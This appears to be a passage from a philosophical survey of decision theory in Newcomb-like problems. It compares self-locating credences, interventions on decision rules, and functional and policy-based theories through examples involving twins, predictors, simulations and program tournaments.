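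The causal calculation with generalised thirding adds up the same gains with the same weights, then divides the total by the expected number of choices. So action a looks better than her policy exactly when a slight shift towards a would improve the policy. No such shift can improve the best policy, so no action looks better than following it.

A policy can also pass the test without being the best. Suppose an agent plays a stag hunt against an exact copy, neither player can tell which one she is, and both want the original to do well. The best policy is to hunt stag, which earns the original 4. But suppose the agent expects both of them to hunt hares. If she is the original, switching to stag on her own would cut her payoff from 3 to 0. If she is the copy, switching would make no difference, because the original would still get 3 from hunting hares. Causal decision theory therefore permits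 hunting hares too.

### When the other player is not an exact copy

Piccione and Rubinstein's result covers agents who interact only with themselves. Cooper and colleagues ask whether it extends to predictors and relatives who merely resemble the agent. They describe the resemblance with a *dependence function*, which takes the agent's policy as input and returns the other party's policy. For an exact copy, the function returns the agent's own policy.

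Their main example is a twin prisoner's dilemma with a complication. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she wakes twice to face the decision. Her twin Dorothea decides once. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting is better by 2 in both columns. But Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

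- F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This function describes a twin, Theodora, who is much like Dorothea but more indecisive. Theodora cooperates half the time if Dorothea cooperates half the time, but only five sixths of the time if Dorothea always cooperates.

Dorothea can reason as if she were being simulated, although no simulation takes place in this story. The same function would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, did what the majority of them did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Two wakings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under generalised thirding, Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

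If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is one of the simulations, her choice matters only when the other two at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. That benefits the real Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at her other waking, which has probability F(p), and the benefit is 3. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

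- 6/7 × 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

A randomised policy is ratifiable only if this comes to zero, so that she has no reason to prefer either action. Three policies pass the test:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third policy is optimal ex ante, and the second is the worst possible. Always cooperating isn't on the list. If the agent always cooperated, the simulations would all agree, so changing one simulation's choice would make no difference.

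A predictor or twin has an exact simulation model of this kind only if the dependence function is a polynomial that one can write with no negative coefficients, because the probability of any particular series of simulated choices is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Suppose Theodora's probability of cooperating were instead 4p(1 − p), which is 0 if Dorothea always defects and 1 if she cooperates half the time. If p were 0, all of Theodora's simulations would defect, so she would have to defect whenever she saw that result. But if p were one half, any fixed number of simulations would sometimes all defect, and she would then have to cooperate.

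In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. She thinks Theodora's chance of cooperating at both wakings equals her own medicated chance of cooperating, 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's chance of cooperating at each waking is therefore √(0.8p + 0.1), which isn't a polynomial in p. Always cooperating is the ex ante optimal policy and is worth 2.9, compared with 2.1 for always defecting.

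Cooper and colleagues deal with the square root by approximating it. Theodora could simulate Dorothea many times, record how often she cooperates, and apply the square-root formula to that frequency. The more simulations Theodora runs, the closer the result comes to the true dependence function. With enough simulations, the only policy that causal decision theory permits Dorothea is always to cooperate. Approximations work whenever the dependence function is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. However, for some odd series of approximations, full of tiny wiggles, the permitted policies can approach almost any policy. The optimal policies have the advantage that some permitted policies approach them whichever series is used.

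### What the general result says

The most general method, which Cooper and colleagues call *generalised generalised thirding*, needs no simulations and no limit. It requires the dependence function to be differentiable, so that a very small change in the agent's policy has a roughly proportional effect on the other party's. The agent multiplies the expected number of times each party chooses by a weight for how strongly that party responds to such changes, and sets her credence that she is each party in proportion to the result. She also takes into account that if she is the other party, her choice may only shift what that party does instead of fixing it.

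In the version with the medicine, they give the medicated Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2 at each waking. The agent's credence that she is Dorothea is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 + 2) = 1/6. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance of two cooperations by 0.2. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, for differentiable dependence functions, causal decision theory combined with these beliefs permits a policy if and only if no slight shift towards any action would increase its ex ante value. The ex ante optimal policies always meet this condition. So do policies that only a large change would improve, such as Dorothea's policy of always defecting in the first version, and even some of the worst policies. The theorem therefore shows that causal decision theory permits an agent to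 follow the best policy, but not that she will find it.

The theorem also uses an evidential standard for what is best. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who bases the forecast on the agent's genes. A plan the agent adopts at any time after her birth can't affect that forecast, so by the ordinary causal calculation she should plan to take both boxes. The ex ante value in the theorem still includes the connection between her plan and the forecast. Someone who thinks only effects matter has no obvious reason to want beliefs that lead to the policy that is best by this standard.

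I also doubt that the credences in the general method are beliefs about where the agent is, because the weights are not unique. In another model that Cooper and colleagues use for the version with the medicine, Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 1/3 instead of 1/6, and she still cooperates. Adding simulations that nobody looks at lowers her credence that she is herself but leaves the permitted policies the same. If the simulations are real, she could be right or wrong about how many there are, but if they only represent a dependence function, nothing makes 1/3 more accurate than 1/6.

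### Poisoned wine and the two boxes for sale

Cooper and colleagues also show that in some problems, no reasonable self-locating beliefs can help. In one, a demon predicts whether there is any chance that the agent will drink a bottle of wine, and poisons the wine if there is. The next day, he gives her the bottle. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100.

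The ex ante optimal policy is never to drink. But suppose the agent expects to follow it. If she is a simulation in the demon's mind, it doesn't matter what she does, because the original won't drink the wine. If she is the original, the wine is safe, and drinking it would gain her 1. As long as she has some credence that she is the original, she should drink, so the optimal policy isn't ratifiable.

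The dependence function has a jump here, because the demon's behaviour changes completely as soon as the probability of drinking rises above zero. The proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and if she is that copy, her choice must affect what it does. Second, she must give no credence to situations that can't arise under her policy. Both conditions are hard to reject, and dropping them wouldn't help much, since any theory that always permitted the best policy would, in some problems with jumps, also have to permit every randomised policy.

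A second counterexample is a variant of the sale in which a causal decision theorist pays $1 for a box that is probably empty. In this variant, the seller simulates the buyer once and puts $3 in the box that the simulated buyer doesn't take. If the simulated buyer takes neither box, the seller puts the money in one at random.

If the buyer and his simulation can each toss their own coin, the buyer should pick a box at random, which again earns him $0.50 on average. Causal decision theory with generalised thirding permits only this policy, so in this case the new beliefs give him the right answer.

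But suppose the simulation reproduces his coin tosses too. The two then always choose the same box, so he should buy nothing. Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends buying a box. Suppose he expects to buy nothing. If he is the original, the money is equally likely to be in either box, so each is worth $1.50 and costs $1. If he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference, because the original won't buy a box, so overall he prefers to buy one. He also wants to buy if he expects the simulated buyer to take a box, since the other box then looks even better.

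The theorem assumes that the agent and her simulations randomise independently, so it doesn't apply in general to programs that are deterministic or that take their random numbers from a starting value in their own code. These programs can still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the best policy there needs no randomness.

### Does prediction require simulation?

Everything so far assumes that the agent has some reason to think she might be a simulation. A very reliable predictor arguably gives her one, because she could base her choice on anything she knows, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. A predictor who couldn't reproduce some part of her thinking would get her choice wrong whenever she relied on that part. Neal notes that Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete", by analogy with computer science problems that are as hard as any in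 their class.

The first commenter on Aaronson's post replied that predicting what someone does may not require a complete emulation of her. This is clearly true of simple predictors, such as the one in Neal's example who relies on age and course grades. That predictor runs no simulation that a participant could mistake for herself, and Neal recommends taking both boxes. Neal recommends taking only one box when the prediction comes from a simulation of her thoughts.

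A highly accurate predictor doesn't have to simulate the agent either. Most people have a settled view about Newcomb's problem, so a predictor could predict their choices very accurately by asking their friends. When the agent is a program, a predictor can sometimes prove what it will output without running it. LaVictoire's version of the predictor works this way, and a short proof that a program takes both boxes needn't contain anything like the program's deliberation.

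Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if nobody simulates her. Perhaps whether she should count something as a possible version of herself depends only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction always matches what she does. I find this hard to accept for people. Someone looking at two boxes and weighing her options has excellent evidence that she isn't a prediction written in a notebook. For a simple program with no experiences, it is less clear what would count as such evidence, or what it would mean for the program to wonder whether it is the agent or the prediction.

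### Knowing that one is the original

Even if the predictor does run a simulation, the agent may be able to tell that she isn't in it. A version of the argument on the website Constructor Theory, which uses an automaton and its perfect simulation, rules this out by definition. If either knew which one it was, the two would know different things, and the simulation wouldn't be perfect.

But a predictor doesn't need a perfect simulation to predict correctly. The predictor might leave out the view from the window, or tell the simulated agent that it is a simulation after finding that this doesn't change its choice. An agent who knew what the simulation left out could look out of the window and conclude that she was the original. Under causal decision theory, she should then take both boxes. A simulated agent without a window might still take one box, which could make the prediction wrong, so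 a careful predictor would try to avoid this difference. The agent would also need to be very sure of her evidence, because a credence just over 0.1% that she is the simulation is enough to make taking one box the better choice.

The same difficulty arises with copies. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins who play a prisoner's dilemma in different-coloured shoes. The colour is irrelevant to the decision, but each twin can tell from it that she isn't the other. To cover such cases, Cooper and colleagues let the agent give some credence to situations in which she would see something other than what she does see. This makes the best policy available again, but an agent who sees that her shoes are red would have to give some credence to being the twin in blue shoes, so her beliefs would no longer follow her evidence.

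### Why a simulation would care about the original's money

The argument finally assumes that the agent wants the original to be rich even if she is the simulation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument may fail here, but suggests that a designer would want to build an agent with this preference. A programmer can easily do so by defining the program's utility as the amount the original wins. Every copy of the program then tries to increase the original's winnings.

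Neal considers a simulated participant who will cease to exist whatever she chooses. If she cares only about what happens to her, as people usually do when money is at stake, nothing she does as a simulation matters to her, so her choice should depend only on the possibility that she is the original. Causal decision theory then recommends taking two boxes for the usual reason. Neal answers that the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the original's. A person also changes from minute to minute, so someone who didn't care about the original because they were different people shouldn't care about her own future self either.

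This is a good reason for the simulation to care about the original, but it doesn't show that she must. The original will continue from nearly the same thoughts and memories, much as the agent's future self would. But a future self will have had the agent's present experiences, while the original will have had only similar ones. If the simulation cares about the original even a little, the prize is usually large enough to favor one-boxing. A simulated participant who valued each of the original's dollars at one cent would still have far more to gain from one-boxing than the original would lose.

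The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder, because both players are real and each collects her own winnings. Suppose the twins are exact copies with the same inputs, and neither knows which room she is in. Defecting still pays a selfish twin $1,000 more whichever twin she is, so uncertainty about her identity gives her no reason to cooperate. The simulation argument works only if both players care about the same player's winnings. If a program in LaVictoire's tournament counted only the original's winnings and assigned equal probability to being the original or the copy, its expected payoff would be $499,500 higher from cooperating than from defecting, the same advantage that one-boxing has over two-boxing. Lewis held that each twin faces a Newcomb problem, but a selfish agent who accepts the simulation argument could take one box from a predictor she identifies with and still defect against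 her twin.

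## Intervening on the action, the decision rule or the shared computation

A self-locating belief helps only an agent who has some reason to think she might be a simulation. Several other proposals change what she supposes when she compares her options, without changing her beliefs about where she is. She supposes that the rule behind her action is different, or that the computation she shares with her copy has a different result.

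### A node for every rule

MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised causal graphs* to compare these suppositions. In these graphs, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, and the mechanism of a prediction is the way the predictor arrives at it.

In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's rule to her action and to the mechanism of the prediction, because the prediction depends on what sort of rule she has. Her action and the prediction both influence the payoff. The graph needs no separate node for her disposition, since the rule already represents it.

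Suppose the agent is sure that her rule is to take both boxes, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about whatever rule she has. The two interventions give these results:

| What the agent sets | Her rule | Chance that box B is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: take only box B | Take both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 |
| Action: take both boxes | Take both boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 |
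| Rule: take only box B | Take only box B | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Rule: take both boxes | Take both boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 |

Setting the action removes the arrow from the rule to the action in the causal graph. The agent then imagines taking one box while the predictor still responds to a two-boxing rule. Setting the rule leaves that arrow in place, so the action and the prediction change together. The expected payoffs depend on what she expects her rule to be only when she sets the action.

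Evaluating an intervention on the decision rule is still a causal calculation. One could test whether the rule affects the prediction by randomly assigning rules to agents before the predictor examines them. A programmer choosing a program in advance makes the same calculation, but she can actually change the rule, while an agent already facing the boxes only supposes that she can.

### Why this is not evidential decision theory

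The payoffs for the two rules equal the evidential ones, but the methods can disagree when the choice is evidence about something the agent's rule doesn't affect. In the smoking problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares tell with a lesion instead of a gene, changing the agent's rule doesn't change whether she has the lesion, so an agent who intervenes on her rule smokes if she enjoys it. They illustrate the difference with offers of binding commitments. A causal decision theorist who would bind herself in advance to one-boxing would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that commitment couldn't protect her from cancer.

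Eells's defence can help an evidential decision theorist with the smoking example, but not with a problem Barnett discusses in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. A house may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest psychologist who never makes mistakes finds out whether the house has termites and predicts how the owner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she wouldn't. Otherwise he sends nothing.

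An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying shows that she has lost only $1,000, and refusing would show that she has lost $1,000,000. Now let t be the probability of termites, and compare the average cost of the two rules:

- pay on receiving the letter: $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t)
- refuse on receiving the letter: $1,000,000 × t

The rule affects whether the letter arrives but has no effect on the termites, so an agent who intervenes on her rule refuses. An ordinary causal decision theorist refuses too.

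### Ignoring what one has seen

A decision rule specifies an action for everything the agent might observe, which matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*. The forecast has to be about the rule because, if it were about the action itself, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes whenever she saw box B full and only box B whenever she saw it empty. A graph of that situation would contain a loop from the action to the prediction and back.

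Suppose the agent's rule is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If she always takes both, it is $11,000, as before. But once she has seen the million, she can calculate that she will get $1,000,000 if she leaves the $1,000 and $1,001,000 if she takes it. To keep to the better rule, she has to evaluate rules as if she had not yet looked. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it evaluates whole rules without conditioning on what the agent has observed.

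Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a person dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the passenger is safe, paying gains her nothing, so neither a causal nor an evidential decision theorist would pay. The driver can tell this and leaves her behind. If death is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, the story has the same structure as the transparent boxes, yet many people who would take both boxes think the passenger should pay.

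The intuition about the passenger may be partly moral, since the driver has saved her life. An updateless verdict is also harder to accept when the agent already knows she is on the losing side. In counterfactual mugging, she must hand over money because of what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. Barnett thinks she should pay but admits that he has no compelling argument for this case on its own. One-boxers don't face this difficulty in the original Newcomb problem, because the agent there sees nothing that bears on the prediction.

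### Physical and logical causation

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the same source code determines both twins' rules. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the graph is incomplete until someone specifies what changing the agent's rule would mean. They describe two possibilities, which depend on how a machine compiles source code (translates it into a program it can run).

On the *physical* reading, changing the agent's rule means changing what the code compiles into on her machine only, so her twin's rule stays the same. A rule of defecting is then worth $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so she should defect. On the *logical* reading, changing her rule means changing what the code compiles into on every machine, so the twin's rule changes with hers. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so she should cooperate.

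An agent whose causal theory intervenes on its physical decision rule takes one box from the predictor but defects against its twin. The agent's rule causes the prediction but not the twin's rule. Both rules are effects of the same source code, and the intervention cuts the arrow from the code to the agent's rule, so it leaves the twin's rule unchanged. Being updateless makes no difference against the twin, because the twins observe nothing before they choose.

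Lewis's comparison of the two problems makes this combination look unstable. Suppose the predictor compiles and runs a second copy of the agent's source code instead of examining her machine. The prediction, like the twin's choice, is then an effect of the source code but not of the agent's physical rule, so under the same theory, she should take both boxes. The theory's recommendation depends on which physical object the predictor looked at, even if the predictor is equally accurate in both cases.

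### Functional decision theory

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, uses the logical reading. It grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier *timeless decision theory*. The agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. She supposes that the function gives a different output wherever anything computes it, whereas a causal decision theorist supposes that this one action is different.

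Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if both compute it. Ordinary effects also count, so if a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output. A mere correlation doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

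In the graph for this theory, arrows run from the function's output to the agent's action, to her twin's action, and to the prediction of anyone who has modelled her accurately. No arrow runs from it to the lesion. The agent therefore cooperates with her twin, takes one box and smokes. MacDermott and colleagues treat the theory as an updateless causal theory with logical arrows. Their framework gives these verdicts, where the evidential theories condition on the action or the rule instead of intervening on it:

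| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, action | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Causal, rule (updateless) | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Evidential, action | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Evidential, rule (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the theory, but in the comments he and a reader develop a case that is awkward for causal decision theorists. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote. They have the same data and reason alike, unless a cosmic ray has affected one of them, in which case the plane should divert to the nearest airport. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would mean a cosmic ray has affected one of them. Causal decision theory therefore seems to recommend that each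 pilot vote to divert, so three healthy pilots would always divert. A pilot who asks what their shared reasoning should conclude would vote to fly on if the risk from cosmic rays is small. Schwarz calls the causal verdict perplexing at first glance and notes that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

### Substituting a different program

LaVictoire wrote a version of timeless decision theory for his tournament. His causal program replaces its own output in the code of the game but lets its opponent read its real code. The timeless program replaces the code that the opponent reads. In a first draft, the timeless program takes each possible output and calculates what the opponent would do against a program that always gives that output. It then chooses the output with the best payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box for a program that always takes one box and leaves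 it empty for a program that always takes both, so the timeless program takes one box.

This resembles an intervention on the rule, and it never requires X to suppose that a program has an output it doesn't have. The simple programs are different programs, and how Y responds to reading one of them is an ordinary fact about Y.

The draft has two faults. First, the predictor may be able to analyse the simple programs but not X, in which case X takes one box and finds it empty. Second, X defects against its own copy, because substitution changes the code that the copy reads but not the code that it runs. The copy would defect against both a program that always cooperates and one that always defects, so X calculates that cooperating is worth $0 and defecting $1,000.

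To correct the first fault, LaVictoire had X try to prove, before imitating another program, that Y's response to X itself will give X at least the payoff that the other program would get. To correct the second, he let X consider programs that respond to what they can prove about Y, such as one that cooperates if it can prove that Y cooperates. X finds that its copy would cooperate with that program. Each copy then has to prove that the other will cooperate with it, and an argument from Löb's theorem implies that both succeed. (LaVictoire warned that his original write-up of this argument had a flaw, for which he later found a fix.) As with FairBot, the two programs cooperate because each can analyse the other's code, and the proof doesn't rely on their being identical.

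### Giving the rule a place in the physical world

Barnett's *policy-based causal decision theory* also has the agent intervene on her decision rule, but it allows only physical causes in the graph. She supposes that she is the kind of agent who takes a certain action in the problem she faces. The node for her policy stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements her decision procedure. For a program, this might be a file of source code or some notes on a napkin.

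The theory's verdict on the twin dilemma therefore depends on where the twins came from. In one of Barnett's examples, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students build machines that follow it. The writing on the whiteboard is the agent's policy, and it causes both machines' actions, so the theory recommends cooperating. In the other example, the professor only asks the students to build an agent that uses their favourite decision theory, and they independently write the same algorithm. The agent's policy is then one student's design, which has no effect on the other student's machine, so the theory recommends defecting. The functional theory recommends cooperating in both cases. Barnett thinks the usual story of the twins omits something important, namely how they came to be alike. But if the agent knows that the other machine runs the same algorithm,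 it is hard to see why she should care whether the students copied it or thought of it separately.

The location of the policy also matters when an agent can alter its own code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who obtains an AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 each unless the agent pays him $100. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. Before he decides, but after he has the code, the agent can alter itself so that it will never pay. Let p be the agent's probability that he releases the virus. By the ordinary causal calculation, altering itself costs $150 × p on average and leaving itself alone costs $100 × p, so the agent leaves itself alone. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he can safely release the virus.

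Soares and Fallenstein thought that a causal theory of policies would lead to the same mistake, because the agent cannot causally affect the researcher's copy of the code. Barnett replies that the policy is the original code, which causes both the agent's later behaviour and what the researcher learns. An agent that intervenes on it will refuse to pay and can expect the researcher not to release the virus. They disagree about how far back in time the agent may place the node she supposes she controls.

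Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, takes a similar route to one-boxing, after decades of defending two-boxing. His *reflexive decision graphs* have separate nodes for the agent's decision and her action. A decision here is the whole state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. In his graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision causes both the action and the prediction. One can simplify the graph by deleting the decision node and drawing what Spohn calls a "shadow arrow" from the action to the prediction. The arrow represents their common cause and doesn't mean that the action affects the past.

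Spohn counts this as causal decision theory because every arrow in the full graph is an ordinary causal one. He gives the usual causal advice to smoke if a gene causes the cancer. If instead the desire to smoke caused cancer, though smoking did not, a rational person would avoid the desire and so would not smoke. He thinks a decision to take both boxes is harmful in the same way, because it leads the predictor to leave box B empty.

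The difficulty is that the agent seems to decide only when she is standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has acted. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and perhaps they have commitments like this too. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, and the weakness is serious. If the agent was undecided when the predictor examined her, her decision didn't cause the prediction. Something earlier must explain why the two match, as in Eells's analysis, and the causal advice is again to take both boxes.

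### Would a better graph be enough?

Some participants in an online discussion of LaVictoire's programs thought that causal decision theory needed no replacement, because it would give the same verdicts as timeless decision theory if its causal graph were accurate enough. They argued that if an opponent can read X's code, a graph that treats X's output as unconnected to the opponent's is inaccurate. A critic replied that the proposed graphs make up for bad decision making by distorting what the arrows mean. LaVictoire at first agreed that a clever causal agent could imitate the timeless program by choosing among strategies, but he withdrew this. If the agent evaluates only its own output and holds everything else fixed, it still prefers to defect.

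In Newcomb's problem, the test of random assignment shows that the graph should have an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision rule, but not from her action. An ordinary causal decision theorist can accept this graph and still take both boxes, because she evaluates her options by intervening on the action. To favor taking one box, she would have to intervene on a different node, such as the rule, and making the graph more accurate doesn't determine which node to intervene on.

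The critic's complaint is justified for the twins. Changing what one twin's machine has compiled doesn't affect the other machine, so an arrow from one twin's rule to the other's can't have its usual meaning and has to mean that the shared code would have given the same result in both places. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody has formalised this idea well enough to explain how an agent could, even in principle, learn such arrows from observation and experiment.

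Schwarz makes the related complaint that defenders of functional decision theory use "would" in a way that conflicts with ordinary English. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if they disagreed with causal decision theorists only about what *would* happen if the agent took one box. If that were so, functional decision theory would be a version of causal decision theory as Gibbard and Harper understood it. But if box B is in fact empty, then in ordinary English an agent who took only that box would get nothing, whereas the functional theorist has to say that she would probably get a million. Schwarz recommends that defenders of the theory drop this claim and say openly that the agent should suppose that the theory recommends one-boxing, rather than that she takes one box.

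### Supposing that a program computes something else

If the agent's decision function in fact recommends two-boxing, supposing that it recommends one-boxing means supposing something mathematically impossible. Schwarz objects that there are no good models of how to do this. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the function recommends one-boxing, then on the supposition that it recommends two-boxing, one could prove that box B is empty, that it holds a million, and that it contains a round square. Barnett adds that an agent could use such a proof to give any rejected option as high a value as she liked, which is the problem of the $5 and the $10 again.

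Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a certain prediction would change if her function had a different output, and people seem fairly good at those. This is a reasonable defence of continuing to work on the theory. But mathematicians can treat the conjecture as an open question because they don't know whether it is true. If the agent treated her own output the same way, she could simply condition on it, as evidential decision theorists do. To avoid following evidential advice about the lesion, she needs to know what depends on her output as well as what correlates with it.

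A defender could ask what would happen if the agent used a different function, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the function that the agent really uses. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would have to suppose that the real function behaved like the new one. LaVictoire's check avoids this step by proving how the opponent responds to the real program, but it works only if the program can analyse the opponent's code.

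Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition describes an ordinary possibility, and policy-based causal decision theory relies on it. But it covers only the agent, not a twin whose builder arrived at the same algorithm independently.

Supposing that the output is different everywhere can also change too much. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist would. One reader replied that the story is incoherent, because the father's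 existence didn't depend on the decision in the same way and the father would have chosen to stay childless. Schwarz answered that the son only needs *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. Both want to see the details, and the theory doesn't yet specify exactly which decisions count as outputs of the same function on the same input.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest a way to avoid logical causation. An agent who conditions on her decision rule but not on her observations needs only ordinary probabilities, and she gets the same verdicts as functional decision theory in all three problems in the table above. The two theories seem to disagree only about cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers think are not well defined. For someone who shares that doubt, the simpler theory may be enough, though it is not a causal one.

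### Does the agent control her rule?

An agent might understand what would happen if her decision rule were different and still deny that this should guide her. Schwarz imagines a blackmailer, extremely good at predicting people, who demands $1 not to reveal a secret that would ruin his victim. Functional decision theory can tell the victim to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

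A reader pointed out that the theory does recommend paying if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay and a fraction b of those who would refuse. A rule of paying costs $1, and a rule of refusing costs $1,000,000 × b on average. Refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse, which makes the theory's advice much less reckless than it first sounds. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer that reliable is possible, and that the victim should still pay. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

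Barnett discusses the general form of the objection, that an agent chooses her actions but not the policy that produces them. He replies that a policy is only a list of what the agent does in each decision problem, so if she is free to choose the action in every problem, she is free to choose every item on the list. People who argue for one-boxing or two-boxing usually appeal to principles that also apply to other problems, so in choosing an action they are partly choosing a policy.

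The reply shows that the agent's choice settles what her policy is for the problem she faces. It doesn't show that her choice affects the code or brain that the predictor examined earlier, on which the prediction depends. Barnett grants that a causal decision theorist can accept his argument about lists and still refuse to count whatever else depends on the policy.

Barnett also has to say where the agent's control ends. If the world is deterministic, its initial state already fixed her policy, and so did the programmer who wrote her code. Barnett excludes both from her control because neither *implements* her decision procedure. This test is clear for a program with a single source file, but less clear for the smoker, whose lesion helps determine what she decides. If the lesion were part of her policy, she would have to suppose that she could get rid of it by not smoking. Barnett thinks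 the lesion is intuitively an outside influence on the policy, but he concedes that where to draw this line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".
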